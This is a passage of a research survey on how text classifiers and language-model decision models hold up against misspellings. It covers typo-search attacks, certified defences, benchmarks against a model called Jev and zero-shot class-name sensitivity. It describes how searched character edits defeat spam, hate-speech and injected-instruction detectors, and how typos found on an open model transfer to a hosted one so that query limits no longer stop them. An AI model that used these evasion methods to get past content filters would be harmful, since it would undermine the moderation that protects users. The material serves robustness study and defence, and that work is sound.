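Adding typos to the training data is easy and doesn't slow the classifier down, but it helped very little against typos found by searching for ones that fool the model. When Pruthi and colleagues doubled the training set with randomly misspelled reviews, BERT's robust accuracy against one-character typos fell slightly. Training repeatedly on misspellings that had fooled the model added only 1.2 points. The models learned the typos they were shown but failed on typos in words they had not seen misspelled. Jones and colleagues added four misspelled copies of each example, which raised average accuracy under attack from 6.6% to 12.2% but lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points.

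Random typos should be an easier case. In *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues (2022) tested classifiers that detect Facebook posts begging for likes. They altered nearly every word in the test posts, choosing at random among ten kinds of change. The measure was again the probability that a classifier scores a random begging post above an ordinary one. It fell from 0.790 to 0.635 when the classifier's word vectors were trained on unaltered posts. When half the posts used to train the vectors were misspelled, it fell from 0.786 to 0.649, hardly an improvement. Simple clean-up rules helped far more, keeping it at 0.751. However, only the word vectors were trained on misspelled posts, so the small gain is weak evidence about training a whole classifier on a company's own typos.

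### Reading characters or bytes

A character-level model takes single characters as input, so it has no word pieces for a typo to break up. A byte-level model takes the numbers a computer uses to store the text. Both can process any string, so no word is outside their vocabulary.

Character-level input helps with accidental errors, as the character-based ELMo's smaller losses under random edits suggested. It gives less protection when an attacker searches for the most damaging misspelling, because the model receives a different input for every misspelling. The character-only classifier of Pruthi and colleagues started nine points below their word-level model, and a single-character edit found by search cut its accuracy from 70.3% to 32.6%. Byte-level models should have the same weakness. Placing a word recogniser in front of the character model raised its accuracy under attack to 55.2%, so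 most of the protection came from limiting the inputs an attacker could send it.

### Proving that no small edit changes the answer

Apart from RobEn's exact figures, most results so far depend on how well somebody searched. If an attack fails, a harmful misspelling may still exist. A certificate rules this out for one message x up to a stated number of edits r, the certified radius:

C(x′) = C(x) for every x′ within edit distance r of x

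Certified accuracy is the share of messages that the classifier gets right and for which the proof holds up to a radius of at least r. Robust accuracy can't be lower than certified accuracy or higher than accuracy under an incomplete attack.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, obtain certificates by limiting how far one edit can move the classifier's scores. (Levenshtein distance is the usual form of edit distance.) Let m be the lead of the winning class over its closest rival, and let G be the most by which one edited character can change a lead. Then

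certified radius = m / G, rounded down

If the lead is 2.6 and G is 1, two edits cannot change the answer. The method bounds G by multiplying together the largest possible amplification of each layer. The proof then takes one run of the classifier, about a hundredth of a second, whereas trying every one-character edit took 29 seconds per news item.

On a collection of news items in four topics, accuracy was 74.8% on unedited text, while certified accuracy was 38.8% for one character edit and 13.9% for two. Testing every possible one-character edit showed that the true robust accuracy was 62.1%. The proof failed to certify more than a third of the items that were safe from such edits because it assumes the worst case at every layer at once. On film reviews, training for provability lowered the accuracy of the same kind of network from about 87% to 67%.

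The method covers small convolutional networks that read characters. It doesn't extend to transformers, the design behind BERT and current language models. Nobody has bounded how much an edit can change their tokenisers' output, and a standard transformer has no finite G.

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, can certify a transformer because they treat it as a closed box and take a vote. They make many copies of the message, delete most of the words in each at random, classify what remains, and choose the most frequent answer. Suppose the deletion rate is 90%. Two particular words are then both missing from 81% of the copies (0.9²), so changing those two words can affect at most 19% of the votes. If the winner has 90% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, the worst outcome is 71% to 29%, and the answer stands. In general, with deletion rate p,

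certified radius = log((2 − lead) / 2) / log p, rounded down

where the lead is the winner's share of the votes minus the runner-up's. In the example it is 0.8 and the radius is 4. The formula covers inserted and deleted words too, since substitutions are the worst case for a fixed number of edits, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also notes in work on cheaper certificates.

Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius. Setting the lead to 1 gives the maximum radius, shown in the last column below. The other figures are from *CERT-ED*, with RoBERTa as the classifier.

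| Texts | Average words | Clean, undefended (%) | Clean, defended (%) | Deletion rate | Median radius (words) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 80% | 2 | 3 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.5 | 88.3 | 90% | 2 | 6 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| Unreliable news | 270 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 90% | 6 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 94.2 | 92.1 | 95% | 8 | 13 |

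This is a strong result for spam, where at least half the messages reach the ceiling and clean accuracy falls by 0.2 points. Short messages are harder, because deleting 80% of "the app crashes on startup" leaves one word on average. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) therefore vary the deletion rate with the length of the text. They report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That would correspond to only four or five more edits in the satirical-news figures from *CERT-ED*, where each word of radius multiplies the count by several million.

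These radii are measured in words, rather than in characters as in the proof for convolutional networks. A radius of 2 covers any misspelling of two words, however severe. It also covers inserting the word "not", so the certificate guarantees the same answer for some messages whose meaning has changed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single adjective can decide the sentiment of a review. Splitting "crashes" with a space takes two edits, one to change the word and one to add another, so a spammer can exceed a radius of 6 by splitting four words.

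The guarantee holds with 95% confidence, and each message takes 1,000 runs of the classifier for the answer and 4,000 for the radius. A buyer could take such a vote using a hosted model. But Huang and colleagues also retrained RoBERTa on texts with most of the words missing, which a buyer couldn't do with a hosted model.

A weaker kind of guarantee may be enough for accidental damage to text. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) uses certificates that cover a population of prompts under random changes, such as invisible characters in the middle of words, but don't protect any particular message from an attacker.

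### When the typo is of another kind

A defence may stop only the typos its designers had in mind. Bitton and colleagues tested this by asking security specialists to get hateful messages past their classifiers, giving them the normaliser's code halfway through. On the 98 messages they produced, the normaliser raised the average score only from 39.5% to 41.3%. Many of the messages used ordinary typos or substitutions such as "@" for "a", which the normaliser's rules didn't cover. Pruthi and colleagues also tried an existing spell checker, which did slightly better than their recogniser on neighbouring-key slips (80.0% against 78.8%) but much worse on dropped letters (73.0% against 81.1%).

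Bhalerao and colleagues combined defences, using rules for separated letters and look-alike characters and, for the remaining typos, word vectors that change little when the spelling changes. This combination's score fell the least under random changes, from 0.704 to 0.673. However, a classifier that used the same rules with ordinary word vectors scored higher on the altered posts, at 0.751, so a small drop does not prove that a classifier is good. The test also used only the ten kinds of change that the defences were built for, so they remain untested against other kinds.

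Another reply is that some defences can be adapted quickly, though only after somebody notices the new attack. Bitton and colleagues point out that an engineer can add a rule without retraining anything. Jones and colleagues rebuilt their codes for words with scrambled inner letters, an attack that cut BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With the new codes, average accuracy was 81.4% with or without the attack.

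Only a certificate covers edits that nobody has anticipated, and only within its radius, the number of altered words it allows. The voting defence also helped against DeepWordBug, which can exceed that radius. Under this attack, RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews fell to 30.0% without the defence and 49.9% with it. On spam, accuracy was 80.2% without the defence and 94.3% with it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models the size of BERT or smaller. Sperduti and Moreo found that researchers have proposed few new defences since large language models arrived, probably because experiments on these models are expensive, and have mostly built benchmarks and measured the damage from misspellings instead.

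## Misspellings and language models, 2023 to 2026

The largest version of BERT has about 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while many current language models have billions. These newer models have also learned from far more text, including much misspelled writing from the web. One could reasonably expect them to read "crahses" as easily as a person does.

Two studies from 2024 did little to settle this. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) applied the typo search of Pruthi and colleagues to film reviews. The five models they described as large language models were BERT, three of its variants and XLNet, which is from the same generation. The attack altered fewer than two words per review on average and made the models misclassify between 50% and 90% of the reviews. Every rate they report is a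 multiple of ten, which suggests they used only about ten reviews per model. A successful attack took 339 to 381 queries on average. They thought an attacker might struggle to send that many similar requests to a deployed model, and suggested that operators watch for and block such runs.

Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, tested ChatGPT on 983 Amazon reviews and 1,101 sentences from film reviews. They call it robust against attacks on the text, apart from synonym replacements, in their introduction, but mention stability issues with small attacks in their abstract. Their findings are clearer for ordinary use, where ChatGPT could answer identical requests differently, even with its randomness setting at zero, and the December 2023 version was worse than the June version at recognising neutral reviews.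 A robustness result for a hosted model therefore applies only to the version tested.

### Accidental typos in eighteen models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. Their typos come from a noise model called MulTypo, which imitates slips on a physical keyboard and involves no search for damaging ones:

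1. Multiply the number of words by a typo rate. At a rate of 10%, a ten-word message gets one typo.
2. Pick a word with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because long words attract more typos. In "the app crashes on startup", "crashes" has a 26% chance and "on" has 14%.
3. Pick a letter. The first letter is exempt, and the last is twice as likely as the second.
4. Replace the letter, drop it or swap it with its neighbour (28.25% each), or insert an extra one (15.25%). Replacements come from the next key to the left or right on the keyboard of the language in question, and swaps involve only letters that a touch typist types with different hands.

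The program then halves that word's chance of selection and repeats the process from the second step until it has made enough typos. It does not change numbers, whether written in digits or in words.

At least 15 people per language judged whether the edited sentences looked natural. For English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences from MulTypo, compared with 4.8 of 15 when the same kinds of edit ignored the keyboard. MulTypo did significantly better in all 12 languages except Arabic.

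The classification task was to judge how a second sentence relates to a first, the same kind of task on which Eger and Benz had tested RoBERTa. At a typo rate of 10%, the Qwen models scored almost the same as on clean text, and even at 70% the OLMo models lost less than ten points. Multiple-choice questions about a passage were harder, and Qwen's score fell from just over 50% to about 45% at the lowest typo rate. The answer options could also contain typos, so the loss doesn't come from misspelled passages alone.

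The small losses on sentence pairs don't prove that the newer models handle typos better, because a model with a low score has less accuracy to lose. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, tested in four languages, got 55.8% of the pairs right at a typo rate of 10%, 49.3% at 40% and 43.2% at 70%, where guessing would give about 33%. RoBERTa had started from 90.4% in English.

The simulated typos may also be too mild. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with errors from Wikipedia's edit history. On the sentence pairs and the two multiple-choice tasks, the Wikipedia errors did more harm than the simulated ones in seven of nine comparisons. But some of the Wikipedia errors replace a word with one that has a different meaning, so not all of the extra harm comes from spelling.

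The next table shows the effect of model size at a typo rate of 10%. Scores are averages over all tasks, including mathematics and translation. The clean scores were calculated from the relative losses and the published scores with typos.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Clean score | Score with typos | Loss in points | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1 | 23.8 | 21.5 | 2.4 | 9.9% |
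| Gemma | 4 | 51.4 | 48.5 | 2.9 | 5.7% |
| Gemma | 12 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 2.3 | 3.7% |
| OLMo | 1 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 1.7 | 9.5% |
| OLMo | 7 | 31.7 | 29.2 | 2.5 | 7.9% |
| OLMo | 13 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 4.3% |
| Qwen | 1.7 | 29.5 | 27.9 | 1.7 | 5.7% |
| Qwen | 4 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 4.0 | 8.2% |
| Qwen | 8 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 2.9 | 5.7% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude from the relative losses that larger models are somewhat more robust, but size makes hardly any difference to the loss in points. The largest Gemma model loses 2.3 points and the smallest 2.4. The largest model's relative loss is smaller because it starts from a much higher score. The loss in points is more useful for a company that counts additional mistakes per thousand messages. Training the models to follow instructions and adding worked examples to the prompt both raised scores without making the models more robust.

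Differences between languages were larger. At the same typo rate, the Gemma models lost 2.8% of their score in French, 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian, but gained 2.0% in English, presumably by chance. The OLMo models lost 3.0% in English and 15.8% in Russian. Scores generally fell less in languages that use the Latin alphabet, but Qwen lost more in English (5.6%) than in Russian (4.7%) or Arabic (5.5%). The averages also cover different tasks. The Bengali average, for instance, leaves out the sentence pairs, the task that typos harmed least.

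### Searched typos against Jev

Two benchmarks from 2026 searched for typos that cause errors in version 1.13 of Jev. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film review that reads "i had to look away - this was god awful". Jev assigns the negative label a probability of 100%. When the search changes "awful" to "aiful", that probability falls to 12% and the positive label's rises to 88%, enough to pass an 85% threshold. A person would easily recognize the misspelled review as negative, since it still says the reviewer had to look away. MulTypo would never have produced this typo, because w and i are far apart on an English keyboard.

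Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 862 questions for *JevAdvBench*, in areas such as support triage and content moderation. For 586 of them, the reference answer is the one Jev gave consistently over ten runs, so the test partly measures whether Jev's answers stay the same. Three AI agents that labelled the questions blind agreed with nearly all of these answers. In the character-level part, a greedy search edits the most influential word it is allowed to change, using up to 1,024 queries per question. It cannot change digits or certain strings from the question. An attack counts as successful if at least two of three requests with the altered text return a wrong answer.

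The search produced 822 altered versions, of which 603 remained after review. The attack success rate on these was 24.1%, with a 95% interval from 17.2% to 31.4%. Successful attacks took a median of 578 queries. The character search used 633,022 queries, more than the benchmark's eleven other attack methods combined.

The attack succeeded mostly because of the search. Hu and colleagues also tried the first edit that came up, without feedback from Jev, and it changed 0.8% of the answers. That figure pools character, word and sentence edits, with 40 questions for each, so it probably reflects one success in 120 attempts.

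Character edits also reduced Jev's confidence. Hu and colleagues tested questions that Jev had answered correctly with a confidence of at least 0.8. When they sent the unaltered requests again, 99.4% of the answers reached that threshold, and none of these was wrong. After the character edits, 72.7% reached it, and 10.0% of these were wrong. A company that referred answers below the threshold to a person would refer about 27% of the edited requests and act on a wrong answer in about 7%.

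Lan and colleagues ran two character-level searches, DeepWordBug and Charmer, on four tasks. Charmer, a method from 2024, searches directly over inserted, deleted and replaced characters. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and its last row pools the four tasks. A success counts as "checked" only if two other language models still find the correct answer in the altered text.

| Task | Correct answers attacked | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, checked | Charmer | Charmer, checked |
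|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 98 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 94.9 | 59.2 |
| Exam questions | 204 | 52.9 | 11.8 | 95.1 | 28.4 |
| Detecting injected instructions | 89 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 92.1 | 56.2 |
| Spam in text messages | 97 | 14.4 | 3.1 | 83.5 | 50.5 |
| All four | 488 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 92.2 | 44.1 |

Typos generated by DeepWordBug defeat Jev's spam filtering 3% of the time, while those generated by Charmer defeat it 51% of the time. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of queries, since DeepWordBug used 115 per message on average and Charmer used 5,756. The weakness that Pruthi and colleagues found in BERT therefore persists in a 2026 decision model, but exploiting it can take thousands of queries.

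Charmer's 44.1% and the 24.1% from *JevAdvBench* can't be compared directly, partly because the two teams count differently. When an altered question fails the review, Hu and colleagues drop it from the calculation, while Lan and colleagues count it as a failed attack. By Lan and colleagues' method, the 24.1% would be roughly 18% (24.1 × 603/822). Charmer also had a much larger budget, and the questions were different.

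### Checking that the correct answer survived

In the table, Charmer seems to defeat Jev on 95% of the exam questions without the label-consistency check and on 28% with it. A search can use any edit that changes the answer, and often the easiest one is to destroy the words the answer depends on.

Lan and colleagues carry out the check with two language models, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each receives the altered task without the reference answer, and both must still reach that answer. The effect is clearest in the combined figures, which cover more than typos. They include successes by any of the character, word and sentence attacks and, in the tasks about robots and driving, by altered sensor readings. Jev originally answered 1,119 of the 1,332 tasks correctly. At least one altered version turned 69.7% of these answers wrong, but this fell to 36.6% when the successful version also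 had to pass the check, which eliminated nearly half of the apparent failures.

The same altered versions had raw success rates of 38.9% to 51.9% against five other decision models, and checked rates of 12.5% to 22.5%. On some tasks, checking ruled out almost all of the successes. In one, where the model has to pick the passage that fits a query and the choice depends on a negation, DeepWordBug's rate fell from 67.3% to 8.2%. Presumably many of the edits changed the negation itself, so the altered text no longer supported the reference answer.

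The check can discard readable messages and pass unreadable ones. Its judges are also language models, so it discards a typo that misleads both them and Jev, even if people could read it easily. The judges are given only the altered version, so the check also discards questions they would have got wrong in the original spelling. This probably matters for a task about predicting the direction of market prices, where the combined rate fell from 85.9% to 19.7%. When an unreadable message has two possible classes, a judge still has an even chance of guessing right. If both judges guess independently, they pass a quarter of such messages.

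In the review by Hu and colleagues, by contrast, the reviewing model is given the original, the exact edit and the reference answer. It votes three times on whether that answer still holds. If the edit fooled any of the tested models, a second round applies stricter rules, which for typos still accept any recognisable misspelling. The edit is removed only if GPT-6.1 agrees that the correct answer changed. This lowered the success rate of character edits from 41.2% to 24.1%. The stricter round covered only edits that had fooled at least one model, so it could remove successes but hardly any failures.

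Such reviews are not fully reliable. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 52 successful edits of various kinds that had passed the first round. The strict verdict matched Claude's in 74% of the cases it covered. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when perfect, was only 0.41. Hu and colleagues had also used Claude's judgements to tune the strict rules, so agreement on fresh cases could be lower. The 24.1% is therefore less certain than its statistical interval suggests. A buyer with a few hundred altered messages can have people read them instead, as Lan and colleagues did for the smaller set of edits they finally selected.

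### Repeated requests and paraphrases

To measure the noise, Lan and colleagues sent each unaltered request eight more times and counted a failure if any of the eight answers was wrong. Their task groups total 16 failures in 1,119, or 1.4%. Hu and colleagues repeated questions that Jev had previously got right and found 4 wrong answers in 2,388 requests, or 0.17%. Eight independent requests at that rate would produce at least one error about 1.4% of the time, so the two measurements agree closely, although the questions differed.

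The other baseline is rewording. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each text without feedback from Jev, and the paraphrases went through the same label-consistency check. On the film reviews, at least one paraphrase produced a wrong answer in 2.0% of cases, or 1.0% after the check. A customer could easily have written any of these versions, so the baseline shows how much of a typo's effect would occur anyway through ordinary variation in wording.

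Charmer's success rate is far above both baselines on all four of its tasks, but DeepWordBug's is not always. On spam, DeepWordBug's checked rate of 3.1% is 3 messages out of 97, compared with 2 for the repeated requests and none for the checked paraphrases. In a task about security incidents, DeepWordBug made 5 of 30 answers wrong, compared with 4 for the paraphrases and 3 for the unaltered requests. After the check, DeepWordBug and the paraphrases had one success each. These counts are too small to show that the typos had any effect.

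Neither baseline matches the attack in effort, because four paraphrases are far fewer attempts than 5,756 guided queries. A fairer comparison for typos would test Jev on random keyboard slips, which neither benchmark includes. The benchmarks measure Jev's robustness to a determined attacker, so how often a customer's accidental typo changes its answer remains largely unknown. The closest estimate is the 0.8% for a first edit, but those edits were meant to do harm.

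### From one model to another

"Aiful" also changed the answer to positive in KEV, Bosun and Liquid D1, three other decision models on which nobody had run the search. AutoTrust and OpenJEV still gave negative a probability of about 99% or more. AutoTrust did not pick up this mistake even though it had been trained partly on Jev's answers.

Character edits in general transferred to other models, but weakly. Lan and colleagues sent only the altered versions that had passed the label-consistency check, unchanged, to the other five models. Charmer's versions succeeded in 93.1% of cases on Jev and in 12.9% to 28.2% on the others. DeepWordBug's succeeded in 20.3% on Jev and in 5.2% to 11.9% on the others. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with eight open decision models, where their character edits succeeded in 6.7% to 12.7% of cases, about a quarter to a half of the rate on Jev.

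Typos found by searching against one model are largely specific to that model, as Sun and colleagues had seen with BERT, so these results don't show that Jev is the least robust of these models. A search against KEV would probably have made KEV look worst. A fair ranking requires a separate search on each model with the same budget.

Transfer also matters for security. An attacker could search for effective typos on an open model, with no query limit, and then send the hosted model a single finished message, so limiting the number of requests wouldn't stop the attack. Both benchmarks tested only typos found on Jev against other models, so they don't show how well typos found on other models would work against Jev.

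Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each class, instead of having the model choose from a list, gives some protection. Lan and colleagues tested this on Jev with edits they had found using the list format, including word and sentence edits. The share of successful edits fell from 28.7% to 20.3%.

Their final test set has a second selection effect. In choosing its 141 altered texts, again of all kinds, they preferred those that had fooled several of the first six models. The drop in accuracy on this set therefore overstates the harm an average edit does, especially for those six, but the set does allow some comparison among the 24 models not used in the selection. One of these, OneJev, comes in three sizes. Accuracy fell from 76.6% to 57.4% for the version with 4 billion parameters, from 85.8% to 56.0% for the one with 9 billion, and from 87.2% to 62.4% for the one with 27 billion.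 The largest was the most accurate before and after the edits, but it lost about 25 points, while the smallest lost about 19.

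## When the class names became part of the input, 2008 to 2025

Renaming a class cannot affect a classifier with a fixed list of classes, because the model never receives the names. If h(x) stands for the numbers into which the network turns message x, and w₂ for the weights it has learned for the second class, the two designs compare like this:

fixed list: score of class 2 = w₂ · h(x)

name as input: score of class 2 = s(x, "technical")

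The function s in the second line compares the message with a string, so changing the string can change the score. But the caller can also add a class by typing its name, without collecting labelled examples or training anything. Researchers call this zero-shot classification.

### Comparing the message with the name

Chang, Ratinov and colleagues (2008), in *Importance of Semantic Representation*, objected that text classifiers treated labels as "atomic identifiers", although people can sort documents into named categories just by knowing what the names mean. Their alternative, dataless classification, represents a text as a weighted list of Wikipedia articles related to its words. It makes a list for the message and for each class name, then picks the class whose list is closest to the message's. A post about goalkeepers can therefore be classified as hockey even if it never uses the word.

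On ten tasks that each involved telling two newsgroups apart, the method averaged 85.3% accuracy without any labelled examples. An ordinary classifier reached 71.7% when trained on ten examples and 92.4% when trained on 100. Chang and colleagues raised their method's accuracy to 90.9% by bootstrapping, in which the program trains on its own confident answers to unlabelled posts. Song and Roth (2014) report in *On Dataless Hierarchical Text Classification* that bootstrapped dataless classification can compete with a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples.

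But the names needed some preparation, because newsgroups have names like "comp.os.ms-windows.misc", and parts of these are not real words. Before running the test, Chang and colleagues expanded "os" into "operating system" and "mac" into "macintosh apple", and deleted "misc". They don't report the accuracy with the original names, so we can't tell how much the expansion contributed.

They did work out how good a name has to be. Suppose each class has an ideal description, and every message is closer to the description of its own class than to any other by at least a margin γ. If each name lies within a distance η of the ideal description, then

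distance to the right name ≤ distance to any wrong name − γ + 2η

The error η counts twice because the right name may be too far away and a wrong name too close, so the classifier answers correctly as long as η is less than half of γ. An imprecise name is harmless when the classes are far apart, like Christianity and hockey, but it can change the answer when they are close, like Christianity and religion. A renaming test that uses only easily separated classes will probably find few errors.

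### Turning the class into a claim

Yin, Hay and Roth (2019), in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification*, used entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another:

1. Write a template that suits the kind of class, such as "this text is about ..." for topics or "the people there need ..." for disaster reports.
2. Put each class name into the template, which gives one claim per class.
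3. Run a version of BERT trained on entailment to get the probability that the message implies each claim.
4. Choose the class whose claim has the highest probability.

Take the message "the app crashes on startup" and three teams, with invented probabilities:

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| This text is about billing | 0.03 |
| This text is about delivery | 0.06 |
| This text is about a technical fault | 0.94 |
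| This text is about engineering | 0.05 |

With the first three claims, the ticket goes to the technical team. If the company calls the same team "engineering", the fourth claim replaces the third, and the ticket goes to delivery, which now has the highest probability at 0.06. The message and the scores of the other two classes are unchanged. The model may have judged the new claim correctly, since a complaint about a crash is not about engineering in the usual sense. The model scores each claim separately, so the probabilities don't have to add up to 1, and the software can detect that all three are low. It couldn't do this if the model divided its probability among the listed options.

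Yin and colleagues also replaced the names with definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database. "Sports" became "an active diversion requiring physical exertion and competition". On Yahoo questions in ten topics, three entailment models voting together got 48.4% right with the names and 26.0% with the definitions. Accepting a class if either the name or the definition fitted gave 45.7%. A program took these definitions from the dictionary without regard to the task, so a definition written by the caller might not do as badly.

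Some errors come from the class names rather than the model. In *Towards Open-Domain Topic Classification*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained an entailment-style model on Wikipedia articles and their categories, and compared it with people who were given only the class names. On 1,000 Yahoo questions, at least three of five people chose the correct class 64.8% of the time. The model scored 58.9%, and a BERT classifier trained on labelled Yahoo questions scored 77.4%. One question asked who said "Do, or do not. There is no try". Four of the five people put it under "Entertainment & Music", but the correct class was "Education & Reference". The trained classifier got it right because it had learned from examples that this class includes requests to identify quotations, which the name doesn't make clear.

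### A new class or only a new name

Yin and colleagues defined two settings for unseen classes. In the partially unseen setting, the model trains on some classes and must choose among all of them. In the fully unseen setting, it gets no training data for the task. Their entailment models scored between 37.9% and 43.8% on the ten topics in the fully unseen setting, where guessing would give 10%.

For the partially unseen setting, they divided the ten topics into two groups of five and trained one model on each group. Each topic was therefore seen by one model and unseen by the other, so we can compare accuracy on the same topic when it is seen and when it is unseen. The figures are in percent.

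| Training before the topic data | Group A, seen | Group A, unseen | Group B, seen | Group B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General language only | 72.6 | 34.9 | 80.6 | 44.3 |
| General language and entailment | 70.9 | 45.3 | 77.3 | 52.1 |

Accuracy was 36 to 38 points lower on unseen classes than on seen ones for the model without entailment training, and about 25 points lower for the model with it. We should expect smaller losses from a renaming test, because these models had trained on neither the names of the unseen classes nor example messages for them, and training had also made them favour the seen classes. Yin and colleagues tried to offset this bias by choosing a seen class over an unseen one only if its probability was more than 0.05 higher.

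Ding and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the class name. Their training data paired nearly 1.4 million Wikipedia articles with 674 category names, some of which were also class names in their tests. When they removed the overlapping categories and retrained the model, its scores on four collections changed by +2.1, −2.9, +0.1 and −1.3 points. The model also performed reasonably well after only 1,600 training examples, too few to teach it much about particular classes. They suggest that this training teaches the model what topic classification is, while its knowledge of the words comes from the general text on which BERT was first trained. A class name missing from the category training therefore need not hurt performance, at least if it is an ordinary word like "sports", as the removed names were. The experiment did not test in-house codes.

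A model can also come to depend on the class names it was trained with. *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification* (Li, Zhao and Scarton, 2024) includes a test in which models sort news items into the four topics of the AG News collection. Flan-T5, a language model from Google, had already been trained on this collection. When Li and colleagues replaced the original class names with others of similar meaning, the F1 score of its 3-billion-parameter version fell from 0.92 to 0.86, and that of the 13-billion version fell from 0.92 to 0.77. (F1 falls both when a model misses items of a class and when it wrongly assigns items to it.) Three models from other families gained up to 0.014 from the same kind of replacement. Li and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5's earlier training on the collection explains the difference. If so, a supplier's demonstration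 on a well-known public collection, with its original names, may give little indication of how well a model will work with a buyer's own class names.

### Label words and answer strings

By 2021, researchers were also classifying with language models that had no special training for it. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (Gao, Ghosh and Gimpel, 2023) describes a method from Schick and Schütze (2021) in which the program adds an unfinished sentence to the message. After the review "Overpriced, salty and overrated!", for example, it adds "the restaurant is" and a blank. The designer chooses a label word for each class, such as "good" for positive and "bad" for negative, and the program picks the class whose word is more probable in the blank. Here the class name is a possible output, but its wording still affects the score.

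Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, combined more than 30 sentence templates with 13 sets of label words to test whether models could decide if one sentence follows from another. Models with up to 175 billion parameters that learned from a few examples did just as well when the template contained an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes as when it asked the relevant question. Templates that asked the wrong question, such as whether the text was sports news, had mixed effects. They report that the models were much more sensitive to the choice of label words than to the meaning of the instructions, and that "yes" and "no" consistently worked best. This matters for any system that pairs a short name with a longer instruction, though the models tested date from 2021 or earlier.

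One reason for the sensitivity is that synonyms split the probability of an answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of asking GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for the most populous nation in North America. Suppose it gives "United States" a probability of 0.50, "USA" 0.30, "Canada" 0.05 and "U.S. of A." 0.001. If the options are "USA" and "Canada", the right one wins. If the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" wins by 0.05 to 0.001. Names for the right country still have over 80% of the probability, but almost all of it is on names that aren't among the options. Longer names are also at a disadvantage, because a string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token can only lower it. Many testers therefore average over the tokens.

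The other reason is that a model may prefer some names whatever the message says, often because they are common words. To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divide by the probability that the name has without the message:

corrected score = P(name | message) / P(name | template alone)

If "Canada" has a probability of 0.01 after the bare words "the answer is" and "U.S. of A." has 0.00001, the corrected scores are 5 and 100, and the right option again has the higher score. When GPT-3 sorted film reviews into positive and negative, the correction raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 71.4%, and raised that of a smaller version with 6.7 billion parameters from 54.5% to 80.0%. But on a task of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, it lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

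In a decision model that scores only the listed options, as in the formula Azizi and colleagues give for open models, unlisted synonyms should not compete for probability. For example, "United States" can't take probability from "U.S. of A." if "United States" isn't listed. The model can still be biased toward certain names regardless of the input, and correcting that bias class by class is a separate problem.

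### Training on descriptions of the classes

A bias toward certain label words can make a classifier almost never predict a class. Gao and colleagues used RoBERTa to sort film reviews into five grades, with label words such as "great" for very positive and "good" for positive. On a scale of 0 to 100, F1 was 46.0 for the positive class but 12.1 for the very positive class and 1.2 for the neutral class. They attribute this partly to word frequency, since "good" is more common than "great".

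Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train the model briefly on texts that describe the classes. For the topic "business", they used the word itself, three related terms such as "finance", a dictionary definition and the first sentence of the Wikipedia article. For sentiment, they used synonyms and short sentences built from them, like "It was terrible." The method needs no labelled messages, and they estimate that collecting the texts takes only a few minutes. The F1 of the very positive class rose to 58.0, but the neutral class reached only 10.8.

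They also checked how much the label words still mattered after this training. In one test they replaced the words with new, meaningless tokens, and in another they shuffled the words so that each stood for the wrong class. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over nine collections.

| Label words | Training on descriptions | RoBERTa, base | RoBERTa, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | no | 54.7 | 58.8 |
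| Sensible | yes | 72.2 | 77.7 |
| Meaningless | yes | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| Shuffled | yes | 64.8 | 65.4 |

The training raised the smaller model's score by 17.5 points and the larger model's by 18.9. After training, both models did better with shuffled names than they had with sensible names before it. Shuffling still lowered the larger model's score by 12 points, so the original meanings of the words still affected it.

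The training that provides this protection also ties the model to one list of classes, much like a fixed-list classifier. A caller who adds a class has to write new descriptions and retrain the model, which is impossible if the supplier offers only the finished model. The caller can still put the descriptions in the prompt. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 on 1,000 test messages from each of nine collections, and accuracy rose on all nine. It rose from 70.1% to 84.2% on encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, and from 80.2% to 83.9% on news topics.

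### How far a synonym moves the score

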